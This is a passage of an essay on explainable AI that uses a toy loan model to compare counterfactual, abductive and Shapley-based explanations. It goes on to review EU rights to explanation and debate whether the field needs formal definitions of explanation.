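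Advice on how to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse, also requires knowledge that isn't in the model. Income doesn't appear in the formula, so no counterfactual explanation will include a pay rise. But a pay rise would lower the debt ratio. The applicant repays 20,000 a year out of 40,000, so with the same debts, an income of 60,000 would bring the ratio down to 0.33. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argue that recourse should therefore use a causal model of how each action affects the features, and recommend the easiest actions rather than the nearest set of feature values. In this case the causal model is one line of arithmetic, but for most features nobody knows it in full.

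An action can also raise the score without making the applicant more likely to repay. Spreading the same debts over more years lowers the yearly repayments and so the debt ratio, but the applicant will probably pay more interest in total. Haufe and colleagues note that people usually assume recourse will improve the real outcome as well as the model's output, and they consider it irresponsible to apply counterfactual advice on that assumption. In their suppressor example, following advice to raise the suppressor X₂ would change neither the output nor the target.

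Changing the model's output is enough for an applicant who only wants the loan, but not for an intensive care unit that uses a model that predicts patient deaths to choose treatments.

### Sets of inputs that guarantee a decision

Logical explanations avoid the choice of distance. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a small decision tree:

1. If the applicant has at most one late payment, approve.
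2. Otherwise, if the debt ratio is above 0.4, refuse.
3. Otherwise, refuse if income is below 45,000 and approve if it isn't.

Our applicant, with two late payments, a debt ratio of 0.5 and an income of 40,000, gets a refusal at step 2.

An **abductive explanation** is a set of inputs S that guarantees this decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which nobody can remove an input without losing the guarantee. If v is the applicant's own list of values, the guarantee is

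for every possible x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

The tree has two abductive explanations for this refusal: {late payments, debt ratio} and {late payments, income}. The second is easy to miss because the applicant's path through the tree never reaches the income test. It still qualifies because the tree refuses anyone with two late payments and an income of 40,000 at step 2 or step 3, whatever their debt ratio.

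A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of inputs that someone could change, keeping the rest fixed, to get a different decision. The example again has two, {late payments} and {debt ratio, income}. The second set is larger but still minimal, because neither of its inputs is enough alone. Changing only the debt ratio leads to a refusal at step 3, and changing only the income leaves the refusal at step 2. A contrastive explanation doesn't give the new values, so it needs no distance.

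Every abductive explanation shares at least one input with every contrastive one. If a pair had none in common, someone could reverse the decision by changing the contrastive inputs while keeping the abductive inputs fixed, but fixing the abductive inputs guarantees the decision. A program can therefore work out all the explanations of one kind from a complete list of the other. Létoffé and colleagues trace this relationship to 1980s research on fault diagnosis.

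To find one abductive explanation, a program can start with all the inputs and try to remove them one at a time, putting an input back if the decision could change without it. In the tree, it can remove income but must then keep the other two. If it tries the debt ratio first, it finds the other explanation. It needs only one check per input, so the running time depends on how hard each check is. For several kinds of model, including decision trees, algorithms can find an explanation in polynomial time. For others, finding even one is computationally hard, so researchers translate the model into logical formulas and use general-purpose solvers.

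If the bank wants to explain the score rather than the decision, the definition must also state how close two scores have to be to count as the same. In the loan formula, late payments range from 0 to 4 and the debt ratio from 0 to 1. If the score must be exactly 0.40, the only abductive explanation contains both features. If any score within 0.25 of that counts as the same, fixing the debt ratio is enough, because late payments can then move the score only between 0.20 and 0.60.

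### Applicants who couldn't exist

The guarantee covers every combination of inputs, including some that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model uses census records to predict whether people earn at least $50,000. Changing one man's marital status to "married" would change the prediction, but his record also says he isn't part of a family, and no man in the data is both married and not part of a family.

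They therefore extracted rules from the training data, such as "if someone is a husband, he is married", and ignored any combination that broke one. Abductive explanations then become shorter because they have fewer cases to cover, while contrastive ones tend to become longer because some easy changes are no longer possible. For one type of model on the census data, the shortest abductive explanations fell from an average of 7.5 inputs to 3.7, and the shortest contrastive ones rose from 1.0 to 1.6.

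Suppose every customer of the bank with a debt ratio above 0.4 also has at least two late payments. Then {debt ratio} becomes an abductive explanation by itself, even though the tree tests late payments first. Whether to use such a rule is a choice between describing the model alone and describing it together with the data, as in the dispute over Shapley values. Yu and colleagues at least make the choice visible, because their program can list the rules an explanation relied on. Those rules were about 99% accurate on average on held-out data, so an unusual applicant can still break one and get a false explanation.

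### Measuring the errors of popular tools

Because Yu and colleagues had defined a correct explanation, they could calculate how often other tools gave one. They used 62 versions of 24 public datasets and three types of model: decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees and small neural networks with binary weights. For LIME and SHAP, they took the inputs whose scores supported the prediction and checked whether those inputs guaranteed it. Anchor, a later tool by LIME's inventors, returns a set of inputs as a rule, and they checked that set in the same way. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of correct explanations when every combination of inputs counts, and the second is the percentage when the extracted rules exclude some combinations.

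| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 → 31 | 38 → 61 | 8 → 48 |
| SHAP | 49 → 92 | 73 → 94 | 59 → 95 |
| Anchor | 24 → 74 | 14 → 73 | 7 → 70 |

Much of the apparent error therefore came from inputs that don't occur in the data. LIME and SHAP also never offered a guarantee, so their figures measure how badly people would go wrong if they treated a high score as a guarantee. The test is fairer to Anchor, although Anchor is designed only to find rules that usually hold.

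SHAP's lead may partly reflect how many features it picks, since a set that contains every feature is always sufficient. Most of the correct sets from all three tools were considerably larger than necessary. The definition also addresses size, because it requires a set to be minimal as well as sufficient.

Yu and colleagues also compared speeds. For the neural networks, their solver took 0.2 seconds on average to find an abductive explanation, compared with 11 seconds for Anchor, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP. On boosted trees, SHAP was the fastest at 6 milliseconds, while the solver took 80. But the models were tiny. The largest network had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 units.

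Marques-Silva and colleagues, who work on logical explanations themselves, think this kind of reasoning is unlikely to scale to large models. Even if it did, it would probably be unhelpful for photographs. An abductive explanation must guarantee the prediction whatever values the remaining pixels take, including random noise, so it might need to include most of the picture.

### Shapley values with a guarantee built in

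An abductive explanation doesn't rank its inputs. Létoffé and colleagues get a ranking by keeping Shapley's formula and changing the value function. In their version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

In the bank's tree, late payments complete a guarantee in the four of six possible orders where they don't come first, so they score 2/3. In the other two orders, the second input completes the guarantee, so debt ratio and income score 1/6 each. Any input that belongs to no abductive explanation scores zero. In the two-input example from the discussion of Shapley values, the input that fixes the output now scores 1 instead of 0, and the other scores 0 instead of 1/4.

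No polynomial-time algorithm is known for computing these scores, so nuSHAP estimates them by sampling random orders of the features. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using 50 test cases from each (20 for images of handwritten digits). They scored how closely the two tools' top five features agreed, from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.84 on a four-feature dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on the census data, 0.05 on a dataset with 85 features and 0.00 on the digits. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP.

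Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that SHAP and the tool they compared it with often measure different things. By "misleading" they mean that SHAP fails to give a score of zero to exactly those features that appear in no abductive explanation. Someone who wants to know how a feature shifts the average output has no reason to expect scores to meet that standard.

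nuSHAP's own guarantee is also weaker than the definition. Because checking every possible input would take too long, the experiments checked only the inputs that SHAP had sampled. A set of pixels counts as sufficient if no sampled image matches it and gets a different prediction. With about 2,930 samples and 784 pixels, a handful of pixels may pass this check even though the network would respond differently to other images. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are accurate for the sample and may not fully match the model.

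The corrected score isn't the only reasonable one either. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) consider a model with three inputs, any two of which guarantee the output. The corrected scores are therefore 1/3 each. But of the ways to change the output by altering as few inputs as possible, four alter inputs 1 and 3, two alter inputs 2 and 3, and one alters inputs 1 and 2. Huang and colleagues propose scores that are higher for inputs that rule out more of these changes. Input 3 then comes first and input 2 last, with scores in the ratio 2.5 to 1.5 to 3 for inputs 1, 2 and 3. They also mention earlier scores based on how often an input appears in abductive explanations. Each of these scores has a precise logical definition, but people still have to choose between them.

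### What European law asks for

Legal disputes can show whether anyone outside the field needs these definitions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

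In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which data it used and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

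The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could decide that it was clear enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't require the smallest change, define a distance or limit the answer to changes that CK could make. Since the right is mainly meant to let people contest decisions, an explanation should probably include data that they can't change but that the company may have recorded wrongly.

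The ruling fits abductive explanations less well. For our refused applicant, {late payments, income} is a correct abductive explanation. But a bank that gave only this explanation would cite income, which its tree did not test in reaching the decision, and omit the debt ratio, which it did test. The words "actually applied" require something like faithfulness, but the Court gave no test for it.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made using a high-risk AI system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't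 already provide it, so it could matter most when an employee makes the final decision using a model's output, because the GDPR right that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it has applied since August 2026. But section 1 contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so an organisation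 could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

Neither the Court nor the AI Act adopts a technical definition of explanation. The "main elements" of a refusal could be the features with the largest attributions, an abductive explanation or the nearest approval. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to let consumers challenge decisions effectively. This purpose helps to decide what belongs in A, but not how to measure distance. A bank using the loan formula could truthfully tell our applicant that one fewer late payment would have been enough, or that a debt ratio of 0.33 would have been, and nothing in the Court's judgment or the Act determines which it should mention.

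## Whether missing definitions are what holds the field back

Few papers on explainable AI state a goal as definite as finding the smallest change that would get a rejected application approved. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed papers and users to support their view that researchers should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. Their surveys show that formal definitions are rare, but they don't show that this is what slows the field down.

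### Two surveys

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| To propose a new method | 77% |
| To test faithfulness | 56% |
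| To be mainly about theory | 20% |
| To propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| To define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% |
| To include a user study | 11% |

At least 45% of the papers therefore claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining explainability or interpretability.

The 11% for definitions is a rough figure. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). That is about one check per question, too few to show the model's accuracy on any one question. If no paper had a definition but the model wrongly answered yes for 12% of them, the result would still be 12%. The question may also have missed some useful definitions because it asked about interpretability or explainability as a whole, so a paper that defined only the nearest approval might have counted as a no. Still, errors of this size can't explain the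 gap between 77% and 11%, and the share of papers with definitions was between 7% and 16% at every conference.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found user studies to be even rarer in a much broader literature. Of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, they found 128 (0.7%) with a human study. They checked only the 253 papers with terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, so they may have missed some studies.

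In their second survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on trained models. Feature attribution was the most common type, but the 24 people who had used it named 16 techniques between them. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 (76.5%) said the methods had helped at least moderately. Asked why they had picked a method, 18 said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research.

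The sample was small, and 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. The survey is decent evidence that users feel helped by explanations, but weak evidence that explanations actually helped them, especially as earlier research found data scientists who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

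### From missing definitions to missing progress

Those who think missing definitions hold the field back argue that if a paper doesn't state what its method should compute, nobody can say which results would be wrong, so nobody can design a test that rival methods could fail. Without such a test, researchers can't tell whether a newer method is better than an older one, and they keep adding methods without settling much.

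Srinivas (2026), a co-author of the position paper, contrasts this with ImageNet in a personal account, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. For years, research groups competed to classify ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs most accurately, and Srinivas writes that everybody agreed progress on ImageNet meant progress in computer vision. Explainable AI has nothing similar, and Srinivas is not sure that it has produced any quantifiable claims about models that have held up.

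The surveys show that definitions are rare and that many users can't check quality, but they don't test this argument. A better test would be whether later researchers reproduced or built on findings from the roughly 67 papers with a formal definition more often than findings from the other 550. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not make that comparison.

### What ImageNet had

Computer vision once had a similar problem. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. After two decades of disappointment, the American defence research agency DARPA began to judge such work on concrete problems, with public training data and separate test data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts this history and lists four parts of a modern benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training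 and test examples, a metric, and a public ranking.

None of the four requires a definition of vision. A photograph has the label "Welsh springer spaniel", and the model either gives that label or doesn't. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that how people collected the labels could leave the benchmark systematically misaligned with the real task it was supposed to represent. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, early benchmarks "followed no scientific principles", and researchers broke the statistical rule of keeping test sets locked away.

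ImageNet worked anyway, and one reason may be that its rankings of models carried over to other data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet but very different in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy scores don't carry over like this, even between similar datasets.

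ImageNet is partly evidence against putting definitions first, since a crude target with little theory behind it served computer vision for about a decade. Its crudeness did little harm because other crude targets would have ranked the models in much the same way. Deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain, however, generally rank explanation methods differently, so the choice of test can decide which method comes out best. Someone then has to say which question the test is meant to answer, and this seems a better reason to want definitions than the example of ImageNet.

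A single contest for explanation methods might also be unstable. Current benchmarks for language models combine many tasks into one ranking, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay reports that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models. A contest that combined debugging, auditing and advice to loan applicants could well have the same weakness.

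### Other possible causes

The most obvious alternative is that **missing ground truth** holds the field back. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that without a correct answer, benchmarks become advertising for whoever designs them. But often the ground truth is missing because the definition is missing. The loan formula is fully transparent, yet it has no correct attribution until someone defines importance.

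But researchers can also have an exact definition and still lack the information they need to apply it, as work on recourse shows. Karimi and colleagues defined recourse exactly, using a causal model of the applicant's situation. They showed that finding the smallest effective intervention generally requires perfect knowledge of that model. Haufe and colleagues report that nobody can get this knowledge from observational data alone. The definition did make clear what information was missing, and Karimi and colleagues went on to develop algorithms that need only part of it.

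Publishing incentives may explain why the definitions are missing. In 2023, Srinivas helped organise a workshop on applications of explainable AI, and the organisers were surprised by how few applications papers they received. User studies are slow and expensive, while a new method is a familiar kind of contribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly accept this explanation, since they ask reviewers to give credit for stating a problem well or designing an evaluation. Their survey also suggests that a good definition doesn't guarantee popularity. Only nine of the 34 respondents had used counterfactual explanations, compared with 24 for feature attribution, although respondents' needs may account for some of the difference.

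**Unfalsifiable claims** are a third possible reason for the field's slow progress. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and colleagues that found one in three papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention and probing on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. In its ratings, no method meets all three standards, and attention meets none.

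Researchers could fix some of this without defining explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a control, such as a model with some of its weights randomised or data with shuffled labels. For methods applied to a trained model, this needs no retraining, and several of the controls take no more compute than running the model once. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders served as a similar control. A control can show that a result is no better than one from a model that has learned nothing, but a method that beats the control may still have found something other than what its label describes.

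**The models themselves** may be what holds the field back, because a large network might have no description that is both short and accurate. Freiesleben and König doubt that networks learn human concepts. One reason is dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and so pushes a network to spread information across many of them. If they are right, no definition of "concept" will make a network contain human concepts. Researchers would still need a definition to find that out, and to measure how much an explanation leaves out.

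Simpler models avoid part of this problem. Nine other respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey used only models designed to be interpretable, and all nine said this had helped at least moderately. But even a linear model can mislead people if it contains suppressor variables.

### Engines before thermodynamics

Some researchers think the demand for foundations reverses the order in which technology usually develops. When Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a conference talk, Yann LeCun replied that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. His examples in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* include the telescope, which preceded optics, and the steam engine, which preceded thermodynamics. LeCun also warned that insisting on theory does damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly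 because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though they worked well in practice.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear empirical signal and explainable AI doesn't. The steam engine supports their point, because an engineer who knew no thermodynamics could still measure how much water an engine pumped for each tonne of coal. LeCun's examples are good reasons not to wait for a theory, but they don't show that a field can do without a way to measure progress. Rahimi also asks for less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi doesn't think the problem is a lack of theory, and asks for simple experiments and simple theorems that researchers can use to share what they have learned.

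The reply goes too far if it means that explanation research has no empirical signal. AxBench and AuditBench produced clear scores without defining "explanation", and such scores helped change Google DeepMind's priorities. Researchers have a clear signal for a few tasks, but none for most of the uses that papers mention.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the view that new methods produce useful results faster than foundational work does. They answer that core theories may eventually enable much larger advances than any series of small improvements. This prediction may be true, but they offer little evidence for it.

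### Genes and species

Biologists manage without agreed definitions of some of their most basic terms, including "gene". According to *The epistemic goal of a concept*, some of the genes in classical genetics are not genes in the molecular sense, and vice versa. Even within molecular biology, the word may refer to different things in different contexts. *When imprecision is a good thing* (2020) argues that this looseness is useful because it helps biologists combine different ways of explaining things. A loose concept of explanation might likewise help engineers, psychologists and lawyers combine their approaches.

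The analogy with biology holds for disputed terms but not for measurements. A plant breeder can count the pea plants with white flowers without settling what "gene" means. *Are species theoretical objects* treats species as something people observe and then try to explain, which would account for why the term has outlived several proposed replacements. Biologists who disagree about what a species is can still look at the same birds, but researchers who disagree about how much income mattered to a refusal usually have only the outputs of their two methods.

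Researchers and practitioners already have some loose agreement about words. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with people in industry and academia, and in 10 of 15, "interpretability" meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. That is enough for colleagues to talk to each other, but it doesn't help anyone decide between an attribution of −0.09 and one of 0.06.

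### Defining the wrong thing

A definition can also come too early, which is why Elhage and colleagues avoided committing to one meaning of "feature". Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss a related worry, that many current methods are so flawed that any theory built on them would be wasted. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests for future methods, rather than theorems about existing ones.

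This addresses the worry about flawed methods, but people can also choose the wrong goal. The statistical association property, for example, would be a poor definition of importance for the whole field because it excludes inputs that matter only in combination. Anyone can find this flaw because the property is written down, but it would be much harder to find a counterexample to a goal as vague as "the explanation should highlight what matters".

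Early definitions therefore seem fairly safe as long as researchers are willing to revise them. Haufe and colleagues accept that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what people want. They recommend writing definitions with the people who will use the explanations.

### Whether usefulness is enough

If explanations help people do their jobs, perhaps nobody needs to define them. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) grants that even meaningless explanations would have some value if they led to better medical or lending decisions, but calls this "shaky footing" for a research programme.

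The evidence that explanations help is also mixed. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no link between explanations and how well people and the AI performed together. In one of them, people tended to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Researchers therefore need to measure users' performance as well as ask them whether they feel helped.

That requires a different kind of definition. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* asks anyone who proposes a method to name a task it improves and describe how they expect people to use the explanation. Researchers can then use decision theory to work out how much improvement is possible. For example, suppose the bank's loan officers see only the model's score and overturn 60 of every 100 mistaken refusals. If they could overturn 70 by making perfect use of all the available information, an explanation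 of the model could help them overturn at most 10 more.

Judging explanations by their usefulness thus requires defining the task instead of defining explanation. This is often better, because people usually find it easier to agree on what counts as a mistaken refusal than on what counts as an explanation. However, the results may not apply to other tasks. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating properties such as stability as hypotheses, and using them as automatic scores only after checking that they predict how well people do at a particular task.

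### One definition or many

People who call for definitions may want one definition of explanation that the whole field accepts, or they may want each paper to state what its own method should compute. Most objections apply only to the first demand. Biologists can disagree about how to define "gene" in general and still say what they counted in a given experiment.

Many critics of the field themselves reject a single definition. Freiesleben and König call the belief in one best technique a misconception, and Haufe and colleagues expect to need several notions of correctness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but calls on researchers to state what they are explaining, their assumptions and how uncertain the explanation is. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a formal definition of explanation the "holy grail" and ask what the ImageNet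 of explainable AI would be, but they don't want one universal benchmark for studies with people.

General definitions tend to leave the hard part open. The definition by Leue and colleagues leaves details such as the audience and the goal to be filled in. A refused applicant who wants to contest the decision would fill them in quite differently from an engineer who wants to drop an input. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) offers a formal framework that treats a model's interpretability as an objective property, "given a fixed set of premises". This makes many claims testable, but people who disagree about explanations are likely to disagree about the premises too.

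Defining terms in every paper wouldn't be enough either. If ten research groups define importance in ten different ways, others can check each group's results but can't compare them with another group's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this problem in circuit research, where different methods explain the same behaviour in terms of whole components, learned features or single neurons.

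For results to accumulate, groups that ask the same question need to share a definition, while groups with other questions can use their own. Freiesleben and König give the simplest case, in which two methods estimate the same quantity and researchers can compare their speed and accuracy. Researchers can compare two programs that compute marginal Shapley values in this way, but not a marginal program with a conditional one, because the two estimate different quantities even though both return "SHAP values".

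### Three proposals for better practice

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from a problem instead of an algorithm, and propose six steps. The bank could apply them to its refusal letters:

1. **Find out what people need to know.** Refused applicants may want to know whether a mistake in their file could have decided the outcome.
2. **State the problem formally.** List every recorded value that would reverse the refusal if it alone were different.
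3. **Design a method.** Try all the possible values of each feature in turn.
4. **Analyse the method in theory.** Prove that the search can't miss anything.
5. **Test it where the answer is known.** Plant errors that turn 100 approvals into refusals, and check that each one appears on the list.
6. **Improve its other qualities,** such as speed and clear wording.

Developers more often begin at the third step and then look for datasets on which their method seems useful. Haufe and colleagues warn that the method's apparent abilities may then be coincidences, because the developers choose which experiments to run and report.

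Bordt and colleagues regard explanations as statistics of functions, so they want researchers to say which specific question each existing method answers, as statisticians do. Even a good statistic is easy to misread. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, but people often take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues therefore expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts, and they doubt that any single statistic will capture something as broad as trust. They also advise using existing measures, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model is fair should compute a fairness metric rather than infer fairness from an attribution.

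This suits an engineer better than a refused applicant, who has no training in statistics. Bordt and colleagues make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which they think people can understand without that training.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for individual papers:

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | a precise objective | a circular or undefined goal |
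| Falsifiable claims | an experiment could refute them | the paper treats them as axioms |
| Faithfulness | a test that matches the objective | a picture that looks right |
| Application | a concrete use | "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | a test with users in the intended setting | only synthetic metrics |

They don't expect any paper to meet all five, and Srinivas admits that the co-authors' own papers don't always do so. Srinivas treats only the second as close to compulsory, suggesting that researchers consider removing claims they can't easily test.

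The last criterion is the most disputed. Freiesleben and König argue that not every paper needs a human study, because someone first has to decide what counts as an explanation, which is a conceptual question. Haufe and colleagues add that experts may reject a correct explanation if the model has found a pattern they don't know about.

Without the last two criteria, though, a paper could pass with a precise definition that answers the wrong question. It could define the importance of income as the slope of the best-fitting line within 5,000 of the applicant's income. In the LIME example, that slope is negative, so the applicant would learn that earning more lowers the score. The claim is precise, testable and true of the model, but an income of 60,000 would have raised the score to 0.70 and secured the loan.
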